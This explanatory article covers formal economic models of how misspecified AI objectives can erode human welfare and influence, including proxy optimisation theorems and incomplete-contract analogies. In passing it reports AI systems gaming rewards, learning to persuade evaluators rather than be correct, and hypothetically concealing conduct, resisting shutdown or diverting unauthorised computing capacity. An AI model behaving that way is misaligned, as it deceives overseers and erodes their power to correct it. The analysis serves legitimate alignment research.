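# How misspecified AI objectives can gradually erode human influence: what economic models show

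## What does it mean for people to lose influence to a misspecified objective?

A misspecified objective is a goal given to an AI system that differs from what its owner or society wants. The system may score very well on that goal while the world moves away from what people would have chosen. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of how this happens, how far it can go and what might limit it. Most of these models measure the damage as lost welfare or misused resources. Only some track whether people keep their influence over what happens next, which they can lose without losing welfare, or keep while welfare falls.

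### Objective, proxy and true utility

An optimiser is any process that searches possible behaviours for those that score highest on some measure, called its objective. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the designer supplies the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. The people the system serves have their own ranking of outcomes, and true utility represents that ranking numerically. A proxy is the measurable objective the system optimises in place of true utility.

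Each action *a* has a true utility *U(a)* and a proxy score *P(a)*. The system picks the action with the highest *P*, whereas people would have picked the one with the highest *U*. The loss from misspecification is the difference in *U* between those two actions. The proxy therefore does no harm if it ranks the same action first as true utility does, even if the two disagree almost everywhere else. But a strong optimiser finds actions that nobody thought of, so a proxy can do badly despite agreeing with true utility on every action people have considered. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts how OpenAI found this with a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded points, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without ever finishing the race.

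A misspecified objective often omits something people care about. People care about many features of an outcome, such as speed, safety, cost and the state of the furniture, and a model can treat each one as a numerical attribute. An unmentioned attribute is one that matters to people but does not appear in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 model, a common formal starting point, concerns such omissions.

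An AI system can pursue the wrong goal because its objective was misspecified, or because it learned the wrong goal from a correct objective. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on each. In the first, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. The objective, evaluators' approval, was a poor proxy for truth. In the second, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned a different goal that also fit the training data, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. A better reward function would help in the first case, but in the second the designers would need more varied training.

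Economic models mostly pass over this distinction. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a single function for the score an AI agent gets from unauthorised work, and lists a bad proxy, a misread prompt and sensitivity to the prompt's wording as possible origins. Such results should also apply to wrongly learned goals that produce the same pattern of behaviour. The phrase "its owner or society" also groups together parties whose interests can differ. A system can increase its owner's profits as intended and still impose losses on everyone else, so the same objective may be well specified for the owner and misspecified for society.

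### Delegation and incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem between people, when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose incentives differ from the principal's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws the parallel with agency law, which covers relationships such as client and lawyer or corporation and director. The principal can supervise the agent only so closely before delegation stops being worth the trouble.

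In theory, a complete contingent contract would align the two parties perfectly by specifying the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that in practice such contracts are routinely impossible to write. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People fail to imagine contingencies, or decide that drafting a clause for each would cost more than it saves. Some clauses would depend on facts that no court could verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

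Each of these reasons has a counterpart in reward design. Designers overlook side effects, try to save engineering time, want things that no known learning method can capture, and plan to revise the reward after release. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, designers have to choose among imperfect objectives, and the results depend a good deal on what guides the system where its objective is incomplete.

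The paper argues that the analogy with a human agent holds even though the human arrives with private interests and a designer builds an AI system to share the designer's goal. The conflict begins once training has fixed a reward that departs from what people value, because an action can then raise the system's score and lower human welfare. The paper calls systems in this position weakly strategic, and reserves "strongly strategic" for more speculative ones that would rewrite their own rewards or manipulate people to avoid a shutdown.

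They also argue that courts, customs and common sense fill gaps in human contracts but not in reward functions. Suppose a robot earns reward for each box it carries across a room, and after training somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker paid by the box, under a contract with no clause about vases, walks around it. She knows that her employer may charge her for the breakage or dismiss her, that her reputation may suffer, and that she would feel foolish. Simply adding a penalty for broken vases wouldn't solve the robot's problem, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. Nobody cares about it if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless it is sacred to those patients, who may then care a great deal.

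Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can read a community's norms and attach a loss to whatever the community would condemn. Reading norms looks much more achievable now than when they wrote in 2018, since a current language model will usually predict that people object to broken vases. Attaching the loss is a separate requirement. A human worker who knows the norm also faces penalties for breaking it, and they concede that penalties imposed from outside are hard to apply to software. A court can make the system's owner pay, but that only gives the owner a reason to write a better objective, and the original problem was that this is difficult to do.

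### The multitask problem

Incomplete objectives cause a particular kind of damage when an agent has several duties and the principal can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model. An agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a private cost. The efforts benefit the principal, who sees only noisy signals of them and pays a wage that rises linearly with those signals. In the main case, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

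A hypothetical support worker will work ten hours for a fixed wage. She can answer calls, which her employer counts, or repair the faults that cause the calls, which nobody counts. Since she gains nothing by favoring either task, she divides her time as the employer would like, with five hours on each. The value to the employer is the square root of the hours on calls plus the square root of the hours on repairs, so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before. An even split yields a value of about 4.47.

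Now the employer adds a bonus for calls. The worker loses nothing by moving an hour from repairs to calls, and she earns the bonus, so she moves all ten. The value falls by 29 per cent, to about 3.16, and the employer also pays the bonus. Even a bonus of a cent per call would cause this shift. A generous bonus might lead her to work longer, but she would have to spend twenty hours on calls to restore the original value. If calls and repairs were each worthless without the other, no number of hours on calls alone would restore it.

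Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and agents respond strongly to pay. The case for rewarding an activity weakens as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. They note that in 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught passing test answers to her class to improve her rating. Besides adjusting pay, employers can restrict the competing activities, or divide the work so that one person does what is easy to measure and another does the rest.

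The result depends on tasks competing for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which effort on one task makes additional effort on another easier. If answering calls taught the worker which faults to fix, the bonus could improve both tasks.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI designers often mistake several tasks for one. For example, "get coffee" is really "get coffee and avoid harming anyone in the break room". A self-driving car may need a deliberately weak reward for speed so that the much less reliable signals about courteous driving still affect its behavior. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the same theory and argues that it suits AI unusually well because the structure of the performance metric is so transparent.

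A fixed wage transfers badly to AI. A salaried worker does her job without a bonus because she brings habits and a sense of duty to it. An optimiser with a flat reward has no reason to do one thing rather than another, so a designer can weaken the reward but not remove it. The habits that a language model picks up in early training may partly fill the role of the worker's habits and sense of duty, but the 1991 model does not cover this.

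### Three meanings of influence

The employer in the example has lost 29 per cent of the value but none of her influence, because she can still cancel the bonus. Many known failures of AI objectives are similar. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the usual result of exploiting a flawed reward as unintended but benign. Finding out whether people are losing influence therefore requires measuring influence itself, and the word covers at least three quantities.

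The first is people's share of resources, meaning the fraction of income, land or computing capacity that they direct. Economic theory gives a reason to care about this share even if every system obeys its owner. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets maximise a measure of social welfare that weights each person by what they owned at the start. As people's share shrinks, their wishes therefore have less influence on what the economy produces.

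People's share of decisions is harder to count, because someone must first settle which decisions are important. A thousand automated spelling corrections matter less than one automated prison sentence. The third quantity, the power to correct, is people's practical ability to change an AI system's objective or switch it off. Having the right to do this is not enough. In 1997 the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to impose one's choice, from real authority, the capacity to do it. A grid operator may have the right to shut down its scheduling software but no staff left who can run the grid by hand. Similarly, the owner in Pinter's model keeps formal authority over computing capacity but cannot reverse an allocation that the AI agent has already carried out.

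These quantities can change independently. For example, a pension fund that hands all its trading to software gives up nearly every decision, but its members still own the assets and its trustees can end the arrangement with a month's notice.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper compares power over AI systems to a fine harvest, which is of little use to a farmer who cannot cook. Likewise, people can command AI systems and still not get what they need. By this definition, a society could be in control without directing its AI systems, and it could lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gained any. This is partly right, since few patients mind who reads their scan. But the definition also requires that people can set new goals when the old ones turn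 out badly. People will want to do that when an AI system's objective is misspecified, and they will need the power to correct the system.

People's welfare can rise while their influence falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and people direct all of it. AI then raises output to 200, and systems pursuing proxy objectives absorb 80. People now have 120 units, so they are 20% better off, but their share of resources has dropped from 100% to 60%. Whether this is a good outcome for them depends on whether their share keeps falling and whether they could take back the other 80.

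Medicine may offer a real case. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 per cent three months after AI support was introduced. If the assisted clinics find more tumours than before, their patients gain, but the doctors become worse at noticing when the software is wrong, which weakens the hospital's power to correct it. This is a single study over a few months, and it measured skill rather than willingness to overrule a machine. A randomised experiment with 2,784 participants measured correction more directly. People labelling data with AI help were less likely to fix its wrong suggestions when a fix took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Neither finding depends on a misspecified objective, but they suggest that if the objective were wrong, fewer people would be able or inclined to correct it.

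### Passive and active, gradual and sudden

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They call it active when the systems undermine oversight, for instance by concealing what they do or resisting shutdown. It is passive when people lose control because they have broadly adopted AI and come to rely on it for decisions and other important functions. Their chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind, and a later chapter on human autonomy covers part of the passive kind.

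The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that scenarios unfold at different speeds, but it does not formally distinguish gradual from sudden losses. One workable test is whether people could have reversed each step at the time. A loss is gradual if they could have, and only the combined steps are hard to undo, as when a hospital retires one radiologist a year. It is sudden if a single step removes their power to make corrections.

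Both passive and active losses of influence can happen quickly or slowly. A ministry that dismisses its caseworkers and hands all its benefit claims to software in one reform may suffer a passive loss overnight. An AI agent that each week took slightly more computing capacity than its owner authorised would cause an active loss slowly. Still, passive losses tend to be gradual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a slow build-up of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence as one route to loss of control. Other researchers call this process gradual disempowerment.

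*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses on active loss of control, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. This is a fair reason to rank active loss as the greater danger, but it understates how difficult passive loss can become to reverse once the necessary skills and institutions are gone.

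A misspecified objective can cause people to lose influence in two ways. An owner who watches only the proxy score sees it improve and delegates more to the system, so people make a smaller share of decisions. And if the system would score higher by staying switched on, its objective gives it an incentive to conceal its conduct or resist shutdown.

Each formal model captures part of this. Pinter's, for example, measures diversion, the use of delegated computing capacity for a task the owner did not authorise and does not value. It also measures the probability of a common loss, an event that destroys part of economy-wide output and becomes more likely as total diversion rises. Models of automation measure the labour share, the fraction of total income paid to workers. The table shows what each family of models measures and which meaning of influence, if any, it captures.

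| Model family | What it measures | Bearing on influence |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objectives under a resource constraint | True utility once the system has optimised the proxy | None directly |
| Correction by people | True utility when people can revise the objective or switch the system off | Power to correct |
| Market prices | Diversion, output, human consumption, probability of a common loss | Share of resources, for computing capacity only |
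| Investment in AI capacity | Installed capacity, and human welfare under private and coordinated investment | None directly |
| Selection among AI systems | Which objectives survive and spread | Indirect, through which systems come to hold resources |
| Falling economic weight of labour | Labour share | Share of resources; any effect on decisions needs a further argument |

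## When does optimising an incomplete objective leave people worse off?

An objective can leave out things that people care about and still serve them well. For example, a navigation app that minimises travel time ignores the scenery, but few commuters mind. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, NeurIPS 2020) examines when an omission must eventually do harm, whatever method the AI system uses to optimise. The answer depends on how the things people care about compete for resources, and on how badly off people can become when one of them runs short.

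### The model

The model has one human and one AI system, which the paper calls the robot. A state of the world is a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s₁*, ..., *s_L*), one for each attribute the human cares about. The true utility of a state, *U(s)*, is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

Resources limit which states are possible. A constraint function *C(s)* measures how heavily a state *s* draws on them, and a state is feasible only if *C(s)* ≤ 0. *C* rises with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses resources and worsening it frees them. Each attribute *i* has a minimum value *bᵢ*.

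The human can change the world only through the robot. She gives it a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and the rest are unmentioned. The theorems assume that the proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, so she is right that more of each is better.

The robot then changes the world gradually. A rate function *f(t)* gives the speed and direction in which every attribute is moving at time *t*, and the state at that time is the starting state plus all the movement so far:

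*s(t)* = *s(0)* + ∫₀ᵗ *f(u)* d*u*

Every state along the robot's path must be feasible, and the proxy score must eventually approach the highest value that any feasible state allows, or grow without limit if there is no highest value. The paper assumes nothing else about the robot, so its results cover any optimisation method that meets these two requirements.

### Unmentioned attributes end at their floors

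Theorem 1 concerns paths that settle down. If the state converges to some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there.

If the final state left one unmentioned attribute, say the diversity of a news feed, above its floor, then lowering it slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged but create slack in the resource constraint. That slack could be used to raise an attribute that the proxy does include, such as clicks, giving a feasible state with a higher proxy score. The robot therefore cannot have finished in the original state, since its path must approach the highest feasible score. The same argument applies to any unmentioned attribute above its floor, so all of them must end at their floors.

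The support worker who moved all ten of her hours from repairs to calls was in a similar position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had also described the pattern informally, warning that a system optimising only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth, 2026). Theorem 1 shows that this always happens if everything people value competes for the same resources.

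Theorem 1 does not prove that people end up worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the final state may be optimal, since people might care so little about the attributes missing from the objective that they would have given them up anyway.

### A content feed with four attributes

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for the sum of revenue and engagement quality as a proxy.

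Suppose the feed starts in chronological order, with revenue and engagement quality at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each. All the floors are zero. The squares of the four starting values add up to 90, so the feed has a little unused capacity. The table shows a path on which revenue stays equal to engagement quality, and diversity stays equal to well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
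|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Unused capacity runs out | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Turning point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Well past it | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the robot only uses spare capacity, and nobody loses anything. It then takes from diversity and well-being, which still raises true utility because the feed began with more of them than was ideal. True utility peaks when all four attributes equal 5. After that, each further gain on the proxy lowers true utility. True utility is back at 18 when the proxy reaches about 13.4, and the last 0.8 points on the proxy reduce true utility by 3.9 points.

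The path affects how well off people are along the way, but not where they end up, because only one feasible state gives the highest proxy score. A robot that removed all the diversity first would reach the same final state, but would pass through worse states to get there.

Whether people end up worse off depends on the attributes' starting values. If all four had begun at 2, true utility would have risen from 8 to 14.1. The outcome also depends on how much people value the unmentioned attributes. Suppose they valued each point of revenue and engagement quality ten times as much as a point of diversity or well-being. From the original starting values of 3, 3, 6 and 6, true utility would nearly double, from 72 to 141.4. A perfect objective would have achieved 142.1, about half a per cent more.

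The example has a turning point, but the loss after it is limited. Lowering the floors for diversity and well-being below zero would change nothing, because the constraint is a sum of squares. A diversity score of −3 uses as much of the budget as a score of +3, so the robot gains nothing by pushing past zero. The paper presents the example as meeting the conditions of its main theorem, but strictly it does not. The theorem needs a constraint that increases with every attribute at every value, and a sum of squares increases only for non-negative values.

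### When the loss has no limit

The main result, Theorem 2, needs a definition. Pick any level of utility *u*. Optimisation is *u*-costly if every path that brings the proxy to its highest value also brings true utility to *u* or below in the long run. (If the proxy only keeps returning close to its highest value without settling there, true utility must keep returning to *u* or below.) The theorem links this to a condition on what people want and what resources allow:

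**Theorem 2.** The set of states with *C(s)* ≤ 0 and *U(s)* ≥ *u* is compact for every *u* if and only if, for every *u*, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes, and every attribute *k* that the proxy omits, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever the floor *bₖ* is below *B*.

A set of points is compact if it contains its own boundary and fits inside some finite box. Because *C* and *U* are continuous, the set here always contains its boundary, so the condition only requires it to fit inside a finite box. The condition ignores the floors. In practical terms, compactness means that if one attribute keeps getting worse, the available resources eventually can't provide enough of everything else to keep people at a given standard of living *u*.

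The proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1. It starts with the set of all states that resources allow and that people rate at *u* or better, ignoring the floor of attribute *k*. If the set is empty, the theorem holds trivially. Otherwise, because the set is compact, it contains a state *w* with the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor of attribute *k* is lower than its value at *w*, the robot can score higher than *w* by reducing *k* slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. The robot has to approach the highest score available, so it eventually passes the score of *w*. Every feasible state beyond that score is outside the set, so people rate it below *u*. The number *B* in the theorem can therefore be the value of attribute *k* at *w*.

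In a two-attribute example from Neth's paper, people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true utility is *x* + *y*, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further point of happiness therefore uses up twice as much of the limit of 20 as the last, and happiness cannot exceed about 4.32 however much beauty is sacrificed. The proxy counts only happiness. If neither attribute can fall below zero, optimising the proxy moves a world from (3, 3) to roughly (4.25, 0), and true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.

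Neth keeps the floors at zero, but lowering the floor for beauty shows what Theorem 2 adds. True utility ends at about −5.7 with a floor of −10, and at about −95.7 with a floor of −100. Lowering the floor raises happiness by less than a tenth of a point, since it was already close to its ceiling. For *u* = 0, the threshold *B* is about −4.3, so any lower floor guarantees that true utility ends below zero.

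The theorem requires the proxy to approach its highest possible value, so the robot must keep accepting smaller and smaller gains that do more and more harm to people. This is a substantial requirement, because a real system might well run out of training time or computing power first.

The theorem states that for any level of utility, there is a floor low enough to guarantee that people fall to that level. In any one world, however, the floors are already fixed, and true utility can never fall below its value with every attribute at its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", which fits a series of worlds with ever lower floors better than it fits any single world. In Neth's example, if people start instead from (2, 2), with floors at zero, optimising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because the floor stops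 the process before it does net harm. The need for a low enough floor is easy to overlook. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to an earlier draft, contains the same theorem but lists only compactness as its key criterion. The published paper adds the low floor as a second one.

The "if" half of the theorem covers worlds where compactness fails. For some utility level *u*, people can then remain at *u* or better while some attribute goes to positive or negative infinity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use those states to build a proxy, and a path along which the proxy rises as high as it can while true utility keeps returning to at least *u*. In such a world, not every incomplete proxy is certain to cause a decline, though many may still do damage. Neth gives a simple case, in which a state is feasible if *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Giving up two points of *x*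 for one point of *y* leaves people equally well off and frees a unit of resources, and they can repeat this forever. A robot that maximised *y* alone would only make them better off.

NeurIPS reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) disagreed about how much its theorem achieves. In the published reviews, one restated it as a near-tautology, that going arbitrarily far must hurt people arbitrarily badly unless there is a way to go arbitrarily far without hurting them. This fairly describes the compactness condition, which comes close to assuming that extreme states are bad. The theorem adds a proof that every incomplete proxy leads to such states if the floor is low enough, even when the designer chooses the best attributes to include. The meta-review recommended the paper partly for "formalizing accepted lore", but noted doubts about its relevance to current systems.

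### Sensitivity

Compactness is hard to check directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore offer a more familiar economic condition, based on what they call the sensitivity of an attribute. It is the attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal cost:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the utility people would gain from spending one more unit of resources on it. Moving resources from an attribute with low sensitivity to one with high sensitivity makes people better off, and the reverse makes them worse off.

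In the content feed, raising any attribute by one point adds one to utility and uses 2*sᵢ* units of resources, so the sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start it is 0.17 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.08 for diversity and well-being. The robot's first transfers of resources to revenue and engagement quality therefore help people, even though the proxy gives no weight to diversity and well-being. At the turning point all four sensitivities are 0.1. When revenue and engagement quality reach 7 and the other two fall to 1, the sensitivities are 0.07 and 0.5, so moving another unit of resources destroys seven times as much utility as it creates.

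Proposition 1 lists three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero.
- *U* and *C* are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute.
- The marginal cost of every attribute always stays above some fixed positive number.

If the state keeps moving away from its current position in a straight line, at least one attribute must decline, because otherwise the rising cost would eventually make the line infeasible. Far enough along the line, the growing attributes have very low sensitivity, while the declining ones are at least as sensitive as they were at the start. Each unit of resources transferred from the declining attributes to the growing ones then loses more than it gains, by at least a fixed margin. The condition on marginal cost ensures that the amount transferred keeps growing with distance,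 so the losses add up without limit.

A small hypothetical example meets all three conditions. Each point of two attributes, *x* and *y*, uses one unit of resources, and a state is feasible if *x* + *y* ≤ 0. True utility is −(2⁻ˣ + 2⁻ʸ), so each further point lost from an attribute does more harm than the last. The world starts at (0, 0), where true utility is −2, and the proxy is *x*. Moving one point from *y* to *x* lowers true utility to −2.5, moving five lowers it to about −32, and moving ten lowers it to about −1,024. However high *x* rises, its increase adds less than 1 to true utility, because extra points add almost nothing once people have plenty.

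In this case the harm comes from diminishing marginal utility, and in Neth's example it comes from rising marginal cost. Neth's example fails the condition on marginal cost, because the marginal cost of beauty is almost zero when beauty is very low, but it is still compact. So the conditions of Proposition 1 are sufficient but not necessary.

The assumption of separate terms is the most restrictive of the three. It rules out attributes that make each other easier to provide or more valuable, such as a healthy community that also brings in advertisers. One NeurIPS reviewer called this assumption incredibly strong and asked for simpler linear utility functions instead. If well-being supported a feed's revenue, a robot maximising revenue would have a reason to preserve some well-being even though the proxy omits it.

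### Mentioning everything is not enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related model to test whether designers only need to list every attribute that matters, as the earlier results might suggest. It studies "tradeoff proxies", which include all the attributes and rise with each of them, but may weigh one against another differently from the way people do.

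A robot that optimises such a proxy ends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. But Cross and colleagues prove that, when the set of feasible states is bounded, the robot can end at any point on that frontier if the weights are wrong enough. A tradeoff proxy that is certain to bring true utility down to some level *η* or below exists exactly when the frontier contains a state with true utility of *η* or below. In their example, an AI agent runs a restaurant and is trained to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both are highest when the kitchen serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is zero.

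In the content feed example, a proxy that includes all four attributes can leave people better off even if its weights are wrong. If it counts revenue and engagement quality twice as heavily as the others, true utility ends at 19.0, above the starting 18. The feed's users and owners remain better off than at the start until the weights are wrong by a factor of about 2.9. With a factor of ten, true utility ends at 15.5, only slightly above the 14.1 that results from leaving out diversity and well-being altogether. A complete proxy can also do worse than an incomplete one, since true utility ends close to 10 if nearly all the weight falls on revenue.

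Omitting an attribute is therefore just the extreme case of giving it too little weight. Theorem 2 is more general because it applies to every incomplete proxy in a world that meets its conditions. Cross and colleagues show only that bad tradeoff proxies exist, and they say they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one. The outcome also depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set. A designer who makes moderate weighting errors can still keep most of the benefit, but if an attribute has no weight, only the floor stops its decline.

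### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 2 concerns only true utility, and its model is poorly suited to measuring human influence. The human makes one decision, her choice of proxy, and the robot makes all the others from the start, so her share of decisions cannot shrink over time. The robot also acquires nothing for itself. At the end of the content feed example, it is spending the entire budget on revenue and engagement quality, both of which people value, but they have lost utility because the mixture is wrong.

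One could add human influence to the model by treating people's power to correct the robot as an attribute. Keeping that power usually takes resources, such as the wages of staff who understand the ranking software and could run the feed without it. If the proxy omits this attribute, Theorem 1 applies, and the robot reduces it to its minimum, along with every other omitted attribute. But the model would count this only as a loss of utility. It could not show what happens once people are unable to intervene, because nobody intervenes in this version. The paper's remedies, which limit the robot's side effects or let the human replace the proxy, require a different version of the model.

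The theorems also don't specify how fast the decline happens. A path slowed by a factor of a thousand still satisfies every requirement, so the same theorem covers a decline over an afternoon and one over a century. Neth stresses that the results concern only the long run, and that deriving a rate of decline would require further assumptions about how the robot moves. The model doesn't add up utility over time either. If a feed served people well for fifty years before becoming harmful, they might reasonably prefer it to the old one, particularly if they expected to replace it within ten years.

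Much therefore depends on when optimisation stops. In the content feed, a robot that halted with its proxy at 10 would leave people in the best available state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which the designer can convey only a limited amount of information about what people want. However small that amount is, some proxy combined with some limited degree of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen with no information, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. The law establishes that a suitable stopping point exists, but a designer who has only the proxy score cannot tell where it is. In the content feed, the proxy rises smoothly through 10, even though true utility begins to fall there.

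## Which assumptions produce the catastrophic result, and are they reasonable?

Theorem 2 guarantees unlimited harm if the set of feasible states that people rate highly enough is compact, and if some attribute omitted from the proxy has a low enough minimum. The philosopher Neth considers compactness too weak, because a high minimum can stop the process before anyone loses, and also too strong, because it excludes every world with a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes two alternative conditions. Other researchers instead replace the proxy that omits attributes with one that correlates with true utility, contains random error or passes an accuracy test. All these results concern true utility, or an expected reward that represents it, rather than human influence.

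### How much depends on the floor

In Neth's example, where true utility is happiness *x* plus beauty *y*, the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 works like a budget of 20 units, and *x* points of happiness cost 2ˣ of them. The best division gives ten units to each attribute, which buys 3.32 points of each and a true utility of 6.64. A robot that maximises happiness leaves beauty only what its floor protects. If the floor is *b*, beauty keeps 2ᵇ units, happiness gets the rest, and true utility ends at

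*b* + log₂(20 − 2ᵇ)

The table compares four floors for people who start with 3 points of each attribute and for people who start with 2.

| Floor under beauty | Units left for beauty | Final true utility | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 2.30 | −3.70 | −1.70 |
| −10 | 0.001 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

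People who start at (3, 3) lose if the floor is below 2. People who start at (2, 2) gain unless the floor drops below about −0.26, at which point they lose too. Compactness holds in every row because it doesn't depend on the floor or the starting point, so we can't use it to tell whether people gain or lose.

The model assumes that the robot cannot change a floor. This is true of some real floors. A fish stock, for example, cannot fall below zero. The harm depends on how bad life is at the floor, and zero fish may mean a less varied diet in one town and famine in another. Other floors are rules, such as a minimum number of nurses per ward. A system that optimises a hospital's costs would score higher if the rule were weaker, but the model cannot represent lobbying to weaken it.

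### A limit to how bad things can get

Compactness fails whenever true utility has a lowest possible value. Suppose nobody would rate a state below −100. Then for *u* = −100, the set in Theorem 2 contains every state that resources allow. This set isn't compact because it is unbounded: attributes can be lowered indefinitely without breaking the resource limit. The compactness assumption therefore excludes any utility function with a lowest value. Neth considers this exclusion implausible, partly because unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

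He illustrates the point by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks the states the same way, so people would make the same choices between outcomes that are certain. With a floor of −10, maximising happiness from (3, 3) lowers true utility from 0.998 to 0.003, almost the worst possible value. Theorem 2 no longer applies, because no floor could push utility down to −1. The objection therefore shows that the loss need not be unlimited, but it leaves most of the worry in place.

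*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* derives a related result with rewards confined to the range from −1 to 1. It compares a highly capable system with two baselines. One is a policy chosen without any information, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is a superintelligent robot pursuing an objective unrelated to what people want, which the paper expects to do much worse. Catastrophe means performance below some threshold *T* between these baselines. To stay above *T*, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

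(1/*p*) × [*T* log₂(*T*/*ε*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *ε*))]

Here *ε* is slightly above the average reward from optimising an unrelated objective. The number *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. It is calculated for the outcome that is easiest to reach.

The bound can be small or enormous. With *T* = 0.5, *ε* = 0.01 and *p* equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. The paper focuses on far more extreme cases, in which identifying a single safe outcome takes terabytes and the designer must list millions or billions of alternatives in case that one is out of reach. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Human values are more regular,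 since anyone who knows that a blackout in Leeds is bad can guess that one in York would be too. An extension of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them, and the paper argues that the groups may be no easier to reach than single outcomes.

### Two balance conditions

In place of compactness, Neth suggests conditions on which states people prefer.

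**Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its floor.

**Actual Balance** is the assumption that some attribute omitted from the objective starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state.

By Theorem 1, a robot that settles on a final state has pushed all the unmentioned attributes to their floors. That state cannot be the best one if Minimal Balance holds, and it is worse than the starting state if Actual Balance holds. With a floor of 0, the happiness example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, because the best state divides the budget equally. It satisfies Actual Balance only from (3, 3), because true utility without beauty can reach at most 4.25, which is worse than the 6 that people have at (3, 3) but better than the 4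 they have at (2, 2).

Neither Minimal Balance nor compactness implies the other. The bounded version of the example satisfies Minimal Balance but isn't compact. For the reverse case, Neth changes the constraint to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility to *x* + 2*y*, with *x* unmentioned. Compactness holds, but Minimal Balance fails because raising *x* uses up so much of the limit, and *y* adds so much utility, that even the best state leaves *x* at zero.

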